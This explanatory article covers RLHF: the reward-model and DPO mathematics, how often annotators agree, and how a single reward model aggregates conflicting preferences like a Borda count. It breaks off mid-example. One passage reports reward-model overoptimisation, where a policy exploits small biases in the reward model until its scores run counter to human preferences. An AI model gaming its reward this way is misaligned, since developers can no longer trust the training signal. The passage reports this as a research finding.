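# How the choice of annotators and the design of feedback collection affect reinforcement learning from human feedback

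## How does training on human feedback work, and what could go wrong when the people differ?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare the system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Developers apply RLHF mainly to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but researchers also use it for agents that play video games or steer simulated robots. The people who judge the outputs are called annotators and are mostly paid contractors. All the annotators behind one dataset form its annotator pool.

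Developers train models on human feedback because good behaviour is hard to write down as a formula. A language model starts by learning to predict the next word of text from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Writing example answers by hand helps, but it is slow, and people cannot demonstrate some behaviours. For example, they cannot move the way a robot with many joints does. It is much easier for them to pick the better of two attempts.

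Annotators do not all choose the same response. Some prefer short answers, while others prefer thorough ones. Some know the subject, others guess, and some stop reading carefully by the end of a shift. The standard method still turns this heterogeneous feedback into a single score.

### From Atari games to InstructGPT

Small systems had learned from human ratings and rankings for years before Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the idea up to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their agents learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to the game score or the task's built-in reward. Instead, a contractor watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose between them. The agents learned most of the tasks from feedback on less than 1% of their interactions, and giving that feedback took 30 minutes to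 five hours of human time. A simulated robot also learned to do a backflip, which has no obvious reward formula, from about an hour of comparisons. Work on agents that act in an environment is still called preference-based reinforcement learning.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) then applied the method to language in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gathering nearly 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. 61% of the time, people preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by the original posters. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Two years later Ouyang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used the same method to train a model to follow nearly every sort of instruction, and called the result InstructGPT. Their annotators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter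 InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size.

### The pipeline, step by step

The system being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible output. To create the starting policy for InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers.

The starting policy then generated several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and an annotator ranked four to nine outputs at a time. Each pair in a ranking yields one preference comparison, a record of which output the annotator preferred, so a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons.

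Next comes the reward model, which gives any output a score. Developers usually build it from the language model itself, replacing the last layer with one that produces a single number. They fit it under the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952 about how scores turn into choices. Write r(x, A) for the score of output A to prompt x. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

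P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores counts. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, which is why, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, comparisons can never reveal an output's score in absolute terms. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is

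loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred output) − r(x, other output)).

Suppose a user asks how vaccines work, and the reward model currently scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is σ(0.8), or about 69%. If the annotator chooses A, the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is −log 0.31, about 1.17, and training narrows the gap by a little over twice as much. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle.

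In the last step the developer trains the policy to earn high scores, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates an output, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The score comes with a deduction for drift:

adjusted reward = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here π is the current policy, π₀ is the starting policy, and β sets how strongly drift from π₀ is penalized. With β at 0.2, an output that is ten times as probable under π as under π₀ loses 0.46 points. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to the kind that the reward model was trained on. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy's outputs and repeat the process.

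Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known result that, for any reward r, the best policy under the drift penalty is π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Z(x) is hard to compute, but it is the same for two outputs to the same prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. If A is the preferred output and B is the other, this leaves a loss on the policy alone, −log σ(β log[π(A | x)/π₀(A | x)] − β log[π(B | x)/π₀(B | x)]). Each update makes A more probable and B less probable, and the update is larger when the policy has the pair in the wrong order.

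### Where the method assumes that everyone agrees

The score r(x, y) depends only on the prompt and the output, not on who is judging. Christiano and colleagues wrote of a single "human overseer", and Rafailov and colleagues likewise derived DPO, which has no separate reward model, by assuming that one hidden reward function generates all the recorded preferences.

The Bradley–Terry model allows for inconsistent answers, but it treats them as chance. Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B, and 70 choose A. The best-fitting gap in scores is log(70/30), or about 0.85. If every annotator finds the choice hard and would pick A seven times in ten, this gap describes each of them accurately. But the model fits the same gap if 70 annotators firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B, even though it then describes none of them.

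Optimising the policy then enlarges the majority's advantage. Suppose A and B are the only possible outputs and the starting policy gives them equal probability. With a β of 1, the best policy under the formula would produce A 70% of the time, matching the split among annotators. With a β of 0.1, the gap in the exponent is ten times larger, and the policy produces A about 99.98% of the time. The 30 people who wanted B almost never get it, even though the data contained no evidence that they were mistaken.

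Hidden context is anything that affects a judgement but is not given to the reward model, such as who made the judgement. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) links ordinary training, which averages over hidden context, to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others on average. Developers often cannot see the disagreement in their own data. To save money, for example, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, although their annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The researchers warned that training towards the average preference may be the wrong aim where people disagree, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority group.

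### Three choices that developers make

Developers first choose who will give feedback. Ouyang and colleagues picked contractors with a screening test meant to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful outputs. The pool was small and mostly made up of English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers said their own preferences also shaped the model, because they wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room.

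What annotators see also affects the results. The InstructGPT prompts came largely from customers trying out OpenAI's models. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which tilted the eventual group towards the company's own networks. More than 96% of the data was in English, and annotators could not see how a customer intended to use an answer. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this made the results worse, although it seems like an efficient use of human time.

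The question put to annotators and the rule for combining their answers are also design choices. Christiano's contractors could call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They also suspected that InstructGPT's tendency to hedge on questions with a plain answer came partly from an instruction to reward humility about what one knows. Any rule that turns several people's judgements into one training signal is a form of aggregation. The usual rule is to pool all the comparisons and fit one score to them, which is a choice even when nobody has thought about it.

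### Four ways to test the result

The easiest test of a policy is whether the annotators who supplied its training feedback like its responses to familiar prompts. Harder tests measure generalisation and robustness. Generalisation is how well the policy performs on prompts, tasks or people absent from the training data. Robustness is whether it still behaves acceptably when feedback is faulty, inputs are hostile or training optimises heavily for the reward.

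*New prompts or tasks.* Stiennon and colleagues' model, trained on Reddit posts, summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries. Their larger reward model also matched people's choices between news summaries nearly as often as annotators matched each other. InstructGPT followed instructions about code and in languages other than English, both rare in its training data, though it often replied in English to a question in another language. The evidence for InstructGPT is weaker because Ouyang and colleagues picked the examples by hand and did not measure the behaviour.

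Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) observed in *RLHF Deciphered* that the people who judge a finished model may differ from those whose feedback trained it, so the policy may be judged by a reward it was not trained on. In an early check, Ouyang and colleagues found that newly hired contractors liked InstructGPT about as much as the original annotators did. However, the new contractors came from the same two suppliers as the original annotators, so they were a narrow sample of new people.

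Even when the prompts and the annotators stay fixed, the policy's outputs change during optimisation. Annotators judged outputs from earlier policies, so as training goes on, the reward model has to score outputs less and less like the ones they saw. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different drift penalty. Light optimisation produced better summaries. With further optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Optimisation can exploit small biases in the reward model. For example, when annotators had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 63% of the time.

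*Faulty or hostile input.* To allow for faulty feedback during training, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because even an obvious choice sometimes gets a wrong click. Under plain Bradley–Terry, one wrong answer on a pair whose scores differ by ten points gives a loss of 10. With their allowance the loss is about 3, and the mistake changes the scores far less. Hostile input comes from users who try to make the finished model misbehave. In one set of tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the attacks came from an attacker model that had supplied none of the training data, to check that the model could also resist unfamiliar attacks.

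A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. InstructGPT satisfied new annotators, but when Ouyang and colleagues explicitly asked it for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The summarisation project's models transferred well to news, but its reward model became unreliable under heavy optimisation. A claim that one way of collecting feedback "generalises better" therefore means little unless the reader knows which test it is based on.

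### What human labels do in current training

Developers now use other training signals alongside human comparisons. In training on AI feedback, a language model compares the outputs. Rafailov and colleagues described a version in which people contribute only a rubric (a written list of criteria), and a model labels outputs for safety or harmlessness. Automatically checkable rewards need no judge, because a program runs the code or checks the final answer to a sum. Liu and colleagues treat both methods as extensions of RLHF.

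Developers' documents show that they still use human preference labels, but developers disclose very little about how much those labels count. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It also says the later stages of training aim to make the models behave in line with Claude's constitution, a written statement of values. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data alongside instruction examples and reinforcement learning data, and Google used the same wording for its Gemma 4 models.

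OpenAI is less specific. It listed material from users and from "human trainers and researchers" among the training data for GPT-5.6. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists users' interactions with OpenAI's products, synthetic data from its earlier models, and work that vendors and experienced professionals created for training, but does not mention preference comparisons. In the Astra system card, OpenAI attributes better alignment partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but does not break that grading down into human labels, rubrics and automatic checks.

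None of the three companies gives a share for human labels in these documents. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, from December 2025, likewise marks Google's methods of acquiring data as not disclosed, because the company gives examples instead of a full list. Checkable rewards probably matter more in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers, and human judgement probably matters more for tone, taste and values, but the published record does not settle this.

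Replacing annotators with a rubric also leaves open whose preferences the system learns, since somebody has to decide what the rubric rewards. Customers now make some of these choices. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes how businesses can adjust Gemini with their own pairs of preferred and rejected answers, for "subjective user preferences that are hard to define" by other means. A business that does so picks its own annotators, prompts and instructions, and probably uses fewer annotators than OpenAI's 40 contractors.

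## Why do annotators disagree?

In most published datasets, two annotators who compare the same pair of outputs pick the same winner between 60% and 80% of the time. If they chose at random, they would agree half the time. How a developer should handle the disagreement depends on its cause. Misclicks need correcting, but if annotators differ in their values, the developer may need a system that answers different users differently. The causes are hard to tell apart because a preference comparison doesn't record why the annotator made the choice.

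### How often annotators agree

Ouyang and colleagues measured 73% agreement among InstructGPT's original annotators and 77% among newly hired contractors, who had not taken the screening test, so screening does not explain the agreement. For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that the researchers who had designed the task agreed with each other no more often than the hired labellers did. Agreement on summaries ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs, to about 85%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. The researchers had mostly let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

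Newer datasets fall in a similar range. *HREF* (2024) had four people judge each pair of answers across 11 kinds of task, after they passed a test on pairs with an obvious winner. *RMB* (2024) had students judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, with a list of features to consider for each prompt. *TaP* (2025) let annotators call a tie, and *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) had annotators both grade answers and pick winners.

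| Source | What people judged | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better summary, ties left out | 72% between labellers, 73% between researchers |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Better answer to a customer's prompt | 73% between training annotators, 77% between new ones |
| Bai and colleagues | More helpful or more harmful reply | About 63% between researchers and crowd workers |
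| *HREF* | Better answer to an instruction | 67% overall, 60% to 74% by kind of task |
| *RMB* | More helpful answer; more harmless answer | 70%; 86% |
| *TaP* | Better answer, ties allowed | Nearly 80% |
| *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* | Winner of a contest between answers | 72% |

These figures can't be used to rank the datasets by quality, because the pairs differ in difficulty and the researchers treated ties differently. High agreement also doesn't prove good judgement. Language models labelling the *TaP* pairs agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) also found that models agreed with each other more than people did, and warned that this may show a shared bias and a lack of diversity.

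### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two people give the same label. It rises when one label is very common, even if nobody is reading carefully. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that would remain if someone shuffled the same labels at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

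An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators each judge 100 items, first choosing between answers A and B, then marking single answers as harmful or harmless.

| | Which answer is better? | Is this answer harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the first label | 40 (A) | 2 (harmful) |
| Both give the second label | 40 (B) | 78 (harmless) |
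| They differ | 20 | 20 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 50% | 21% |
| Alpha | 0.60 | 0.06 |

In the second task, the annotators use "harmless" 88% of the time. Two people labeling at random at that rate would agree on about 79 items in 100, so the annotators' 80 matches are almost no evidence that they agree more than chance would produce. For graded scales, alpha can also count ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa correct for chance similarly.

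The same gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement appears in real data. In *PIVOTSBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand relationships between people, annotators gave identical labels 86% of the time on one dimension, yet alpha was only 0.64. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators agreed on the winner 72% of the time, but kappa was 0.42. A low value does not prove that annotators were careless. When the same annotators were asked whether an answer was complete, they rarely said yes, and kappa was 0.41. Gwet's AC1, which depends less on how common each label is, was 0.85 for the same judgments.

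Neither kind of measure shows why annotators disagree. If every annotator picks the better answer 84% of the time and makes a mistake the rest of the time, two annotators will agree about 73% of the time. They will also agree 73% of the time if annotators are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split, with firm preferences, on the other 54%.

Collecting more labels per item helps researchers see whether opinion on it clusters or splits. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected enough to do this, with 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts. But when opinion splits, researchers still can't tell from these ratings whether the same people would rate the answer the same way on another day.

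### What could lie behind a split choice

Carelessness is the simplest explanation. An annotator who skims or guesses will often contradict their own earlier answers, on easy pairs as well as hard ones. Careful annotators can also disagree when a prompt or instruction is ambiguous, because each may choose the answer that fits their own reading of the task. Clearer wording should then lead them to agree.

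Annotators may also agree on what the prompt means but interpret a word in the question they are asked differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. They can then disagree even if each is consistent. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 62% of the time when one question covered everything, but 69% when asked only about helpfulness and 67% when asked only about safety. Some of the disagreement on the single question therefore probably came from people trading helpfulness against safety in different ways.

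Other annotators have no settled opinion and form one on the spot from whatever catches their attention, so rewording the question can change their answer. Annotators who disagree because of stable differences in values should give the same answer a week later or when the question is reworded, and that answer should be consistent with their other judgements.

The most informative way to test why annotators disagree is to ask the same person to compare the same answers again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Choices they had first marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on those marked "much better". The sample is small, but the result is consistent with annotators having little preference between the answers in many close pairs.

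### What the disputed answers look like

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) read the pairs of answers that divided annotators in two datasets built largely from real users' requests. In MultiPref, two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowd workers judged each of 10,461 pairs (*ResponseRank*, 2025). In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer separately.

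Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different answers, leaving out cases where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, with a kappa of 0.27. In HelpSteer2, 24% diverged, with a kappa of 0.39. Each answer had at least one annotator who clearly preferred it in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

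The researchers identified ten causes of disagreement by examining 100 pairs of answers from each dataset that annotators had disagreed about. Three of the researchers then labelled the causes in 50 more pairs from each, and a pair could have several. Answer length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. For instance, when a user asked whether gold or silver makes the better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. Vague prompts contributed to about a fifth of cases in both datasets, and errors in the answers contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Refusals mattered more in MultiPref, where people disagreed about whether a model should decline or which of two refusals was better.

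Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotator error. Their analysis is evidence against factual mistakes in the answers causing most disagreements. It is weaker evidence about the annotators, because the researchers inferred their motives from the text. If an annotator chooses at random between a long answer and a short one, the result looks like a disagreement over length. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas just under 0.6.

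### Is it the item, the annotator or the task?

If some pairs are intrinsically divisive, people should disagree about them however the question is asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this with 33 students on a graduate computer science course, who judged 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data in two formats, at different times. In one format, they scored each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better answer or said they had no preference, and rated how large the difference was. The same two students judged each pair in both formats. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

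The format hardly changed overall agreement. Two students reached the same verdict 59% of the time (kappa 0.40) when they chose directly, and 54% of the time (kappa 0.38) when their verdicts were derived from separate scores. These results don't support the common claim that comparisons are more reliable than scores.

People disputed mostly different items in the two formats. The researchers called an item ambiguous if the two students' judgements lay at least three points apart. The overlap between the sets of ambiguous items in the two formats was only 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the sets are identical. Very few items were ambiguous in every condition, so the researchers attributed ambiguity mainly to the task format and the choice of annotators.

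That conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. A student's own judgments in the two formats matched 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different students' judgments matched within one format. Correcting for chance widens the gap somewhat, with a kappa of 0.50 for the same student. But no student repeated a format, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary changes of mind between sessions. With only two judges per pair, one such change can turn agreement on a pair into disagreement. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that a fixed set of difficult pairs causes most of the disagreement.

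### Asking the same person twice

Two larger datasets make it possible to compare people with themselves. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people from 75 countries, including samples meant to match the British and American populations. Participants first described their backgrounds and values in a survey, then held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models on topics they chose. The researchers asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial.

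Up to four models answered each opening prompt. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model. Kirk and colleagues chose the slider to capture how strongly people felt, but acknowledged that it is demanding and adds noise to each person's scores.

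In the survey, people broadly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. Value alignment averaged 54, with ratings spread across the scale. People's preferences still differed after the researchers matched conversations in which people asked the same thing, such as whether God exists, a question asked by seven religious and seven irreligious participants. No model was the favourite in more than 45% of the American sample's opening rounds.

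In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (most harmful). They chose mainly borderline prompts from a set in which a language model had written versions of each request at 11 levels of harm. They then gave GPT-4.1 the ratings for 100 prompts and had it predict each person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average when it was given that person's own ratings, and by about 25 when it was given the group's average ratings.

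People's judgements therefore follow some personal pattern, which carelessness alone would not produce. Part of that pattern may come from how each person uses the scale, since someone who rates everything high is easy to predict whatever their values. Demographic and psychological traits on their own explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings.

### The case that many answers are not preferences

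Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used both datasets to question an assumption behind RLHF. Researchers argue about how to combine preferences, they wrote, but rarely check that annotators have any. Survey researchers met this problem in the 1960s, when people who answered the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues divided annotators' responses into four types:

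- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone with no opinion on the matter, who responds because the task requires it. The researchers would exclude such answers or give them less weight.
- A *constructed preference* is a view that someone assembles on the spot and that shifts with the context. It carries some information, but calls for better questions and cautious reading.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a faulty task or a misunderstanding. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.
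- A *genuine preference* reflects a person's real values or tastes, even if they are not fully settled. Only this type is ready for training, including methods that preserve disagreement.

Four proposed consistency checks for sorting responses are to repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of its options, and compare answers to different items about the same value. None of these checks detects annotators who interpret "helpful" differently from one another but apply their own interpretation consistently. Researchers have to ask annotators what they meant or compare how groups use the scale to detect those differences.

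Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PRISM dataset for cases where one person had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. They found 44 cases and judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, four to be artifacts and one to be a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another was asked to score a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and gave it 87 and then 54. A reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive.

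These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often. The researchers selected the 44 because they were inconsistent, so the 57% share of non-attitudes describes only that group. They also considered content when sorting, so if they could think of no plausible preference about a greeting, they called the annotator's answer a non-attitude. More broadly, they counted 136 inconsistencies among 683 similar pairs, or 20%. The model's answer was identical in only 65 of the 136, and a person may have good reason to score different answers differently.

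PluriHarms compared ratings for seven pairs of similar prompts. The researchers judged three pairs to be equivalent in meaning, yet 17% of the ratings on these differed by more than 30 points between the two prompts. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a request that the researchers considered the same. In each of the other four pairs, one prompt should have seemed worse, but 8% of the ratings scored the other prompt as clearly worse.

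The rate of large differences ranged from 5% for a pair about Goldman Sachs executives to 24% for the reactor pair. One researcher had decided which prompts were equivalent, and the reactor prompts differed in emphasis, since one was about ignoring alarms and the other about maximising power. Most people passed the test, with 71% of ratings on equivalent pairs within 15 points of each other.

### What filtering removes

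Ghafouri and colleagues reported that removing highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points, but their detailed results support smaller effects.

Researchers measured inconsistency by having three language models sort the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and theme, they divided the spread of the ratings by the spread expected from random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how much the ratings varied. The average annotator scored below 1, which indicates some structure in most people's judgements.

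Less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful than more consistent annotators did, by an average of 13.19 points. Removing the less consistent annotators would raise the overall mean by less than that, about 6.6 points if the two groups are the same size.

To reach a verdict on each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether the rating exceeded 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 (7.3%) changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, although a developer would apply only one filter. Since most of the prompts are borderline, some verdicts would probably flip with any change of annotators, and a comparison with random halves would show how many.

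A deeper problem with using the ratio to measure bad data is that a theme can contain both a mild question and an alarming one, because Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful the prompts were. A careful annotator should rate those prompts differently. An annotator who rates every mention of self-harm as severe would look more consistent while making fewer distinctions. Ratings close to 100 also have little room to vary, which may add to the effect.

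Filtering out inconsistent annotators would probably leave the pool's demographic mix much as it was, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predict inconsistency. But it would change the mix of opinion. The correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65, so a filter would remove many of the more permissive annotators. This would correct a bias if their permissiveness comes from not thinking hard, but it would exclude one side of a disagreement if they hold a considered view. The ratio can't be used to distinguish these cases, and the researchers left open whether filtering improves a reward model at all.

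Their narrower argument still holds despite these objections. Some people contradict themselves on the same question, and inattention may not fully explain this, since the researchers report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. A method that treats every dissenting label as a minority opinion will preserve some answers that don't reflect anyone's opinion.

### The case that disagreement is information

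Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, have the opposite worry, that developers throw away real differences. They call legitimate disagreement "human label variation" and distinguish it from errors caused by sloppiness, misread instructions or a faulty interface. It occurs even in tasks that seem factual. When 100 people judged whether "advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a statement about technological advances in general, 82 said it did, 17 were neutral and one saw a contradiction. The answer depends on how far the annotator takes a general claim about technology to cover electronics.

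Xu and colleagues argue that developers should preserve such variation as an end in itself (the German *Selbstzweck* of the title), whether or not it improves a model's performance. Their position paper takes its estimate that errors explain less than a quarter of disagreement in preference data from *Diverging Preferences*, so the estimate has the same limits as that evidence. Their practical request, that developers publish each annotator's labels, is easier to accept. HelpSteer2 originally supplied only averaged scores and left out pairs with high disagreement, so outsiders could not study the disagreements.

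Annotators can also appear to disagree because they must choose one answer when they would accept both. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), twenty Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts about local life without a forced choice. Each prompt had three answers, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers won majority approval. For example, an answer about the country's independence could reasonably give 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed, but a method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard one of them.

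The 79% figure is weaker evidence about culture than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had approved answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The evidence for coherent local viewpoints has to come from the reasons participants wrote down, some of which did appeal to local or practical considerations. The numbers do show that people often find several answers acceptable, which a record of winners and losers cannot show.

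Xu and colleagues accept that some disagreement comes from errors, which better training and clearer guidelines can reduce, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some comes from genuine differences in preference. They disagree about how to treat a dissenting label when nobody has checked its cause. To check, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each annotator some items twice, with at least 20 other items in between, so that repeats make up 5% to 8% of that annotator's items. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. If people match their own earlier choices much more often than they match one another's, annotators have stable differences that a developer could learn from. If they do not, much of the disagreement comes from individual annotators choosing inconsistently.

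## What does a single reward model learn from people who disagree?

Researchers have proved that, in an idealised setting, a single reward model trained on comparisons from annotators with stable, conflicting preferences ranks outputs by how often each one wins its comparisons. The model's scores need not match any annotator's view or the average value that people place on each output. Training therefore works like an election under one particular voting rule, and has that rule's strengths and weaknesses.

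### Training counts wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved the result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. In their model, how much a person values an output depends on the output and on hidden context, such as who the person is. The person picks whichever output they value more, or picks at random if the two are equal. If p(a, b) is the share of judgements in which output a beats output b, the Borda count of a is its average win rate against all N possible outputs:

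BC(a) = [p(a, b₁) + p(a, b₂) + … + p(a, b_N)] / N.

Under the theorem, Bradley–Terry training scores *a* above *b* exactly when *a* has the higher Borda count. Each option's count includes a comparison with itself, which counts as half a win.

A short proof appears in Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that applies social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Training reaches its lowest loss when, for every output, the win rate that the model predicts equals the win rate in the data:

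BC(a) = the average of σ(r(a) − r(c)) over all outputs c.

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of the score r(a) for every output, so an output that wins more often must have a higher score.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each output any score without affecting the others. It describes the order of the scores but not their sizes. Halpern and colleagues extend it to cases where developers draw some outputs more often than others, so that wins against the frequent outputs count for more. They trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

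Another way to compute an output's Borda count is to average its percentile in each person's ranking. If two people both rank an output first, they contribute the same amount to its count, even if one finds it life-changing and the other finds it only slightly better than the rest.

### A mild majority can outvote a strong minority

*Distributional Preference Learning* describes a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. In a numerical example of such a case, answer G explains the grant and answer M covers other material.

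| | Value of M | Value of G |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of users | 1 | 0 |
| 20% of users | 0 | 10 |
| Average over all users | 0.8 | 2 |
| Share of comparisons won | 80% | 20% |

The average utility across all users is 2 for G and 0.8 for M. But M wins four comparisons in five, so the trained reward model scores M higher than G by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

Optimisation then enlarges this lead, as it did with the 70–30 split described earlier. If the starting policy produces M and G equally often, a drift penalty of 1 gives M 80% of the outputs, and a penalty of 0.1 gives it over 99.999%. The starting policy matters less as the penalty weakens. If it produces G 90% of the time, M ends up with 31% of the outputs under a penalty of 1, but still over 99.99% under a penalty of 0.1.

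This sharpening would also happen under other ways of combining preferences. A reward model that learned average utility would put G ahead by 1.2, and a drift penalty of 0.1 would then give G over 99.999% of the outputs, leaving 80% of users with the answer they like less. The aggregation rule determines which answer the policy favors, and the drift penalty determines how often it still gives the other one. Halpern and colleagues describe the extreme case as preference collapse, in which the policy concentrates on a few high-scoring outputs even though the reward would support a wider range.

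Some developers amplify the majority's preference earlier, by collecting several labels for each pair and keeping only the most common choice. With five labels per pair, M would win 94% of the recorded comparisons instead of 80%, which would double the gap in scores. As the number of labels per pair grows, the ranking moves from the Borda count to the Copeland rule, which ranks each output by how many others it beats in a majority vote.

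### Showing a third answer can change the winner

The Borda count depends on which outputs annotators see. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A > B > C, and the other 40% rank them B > C > A.

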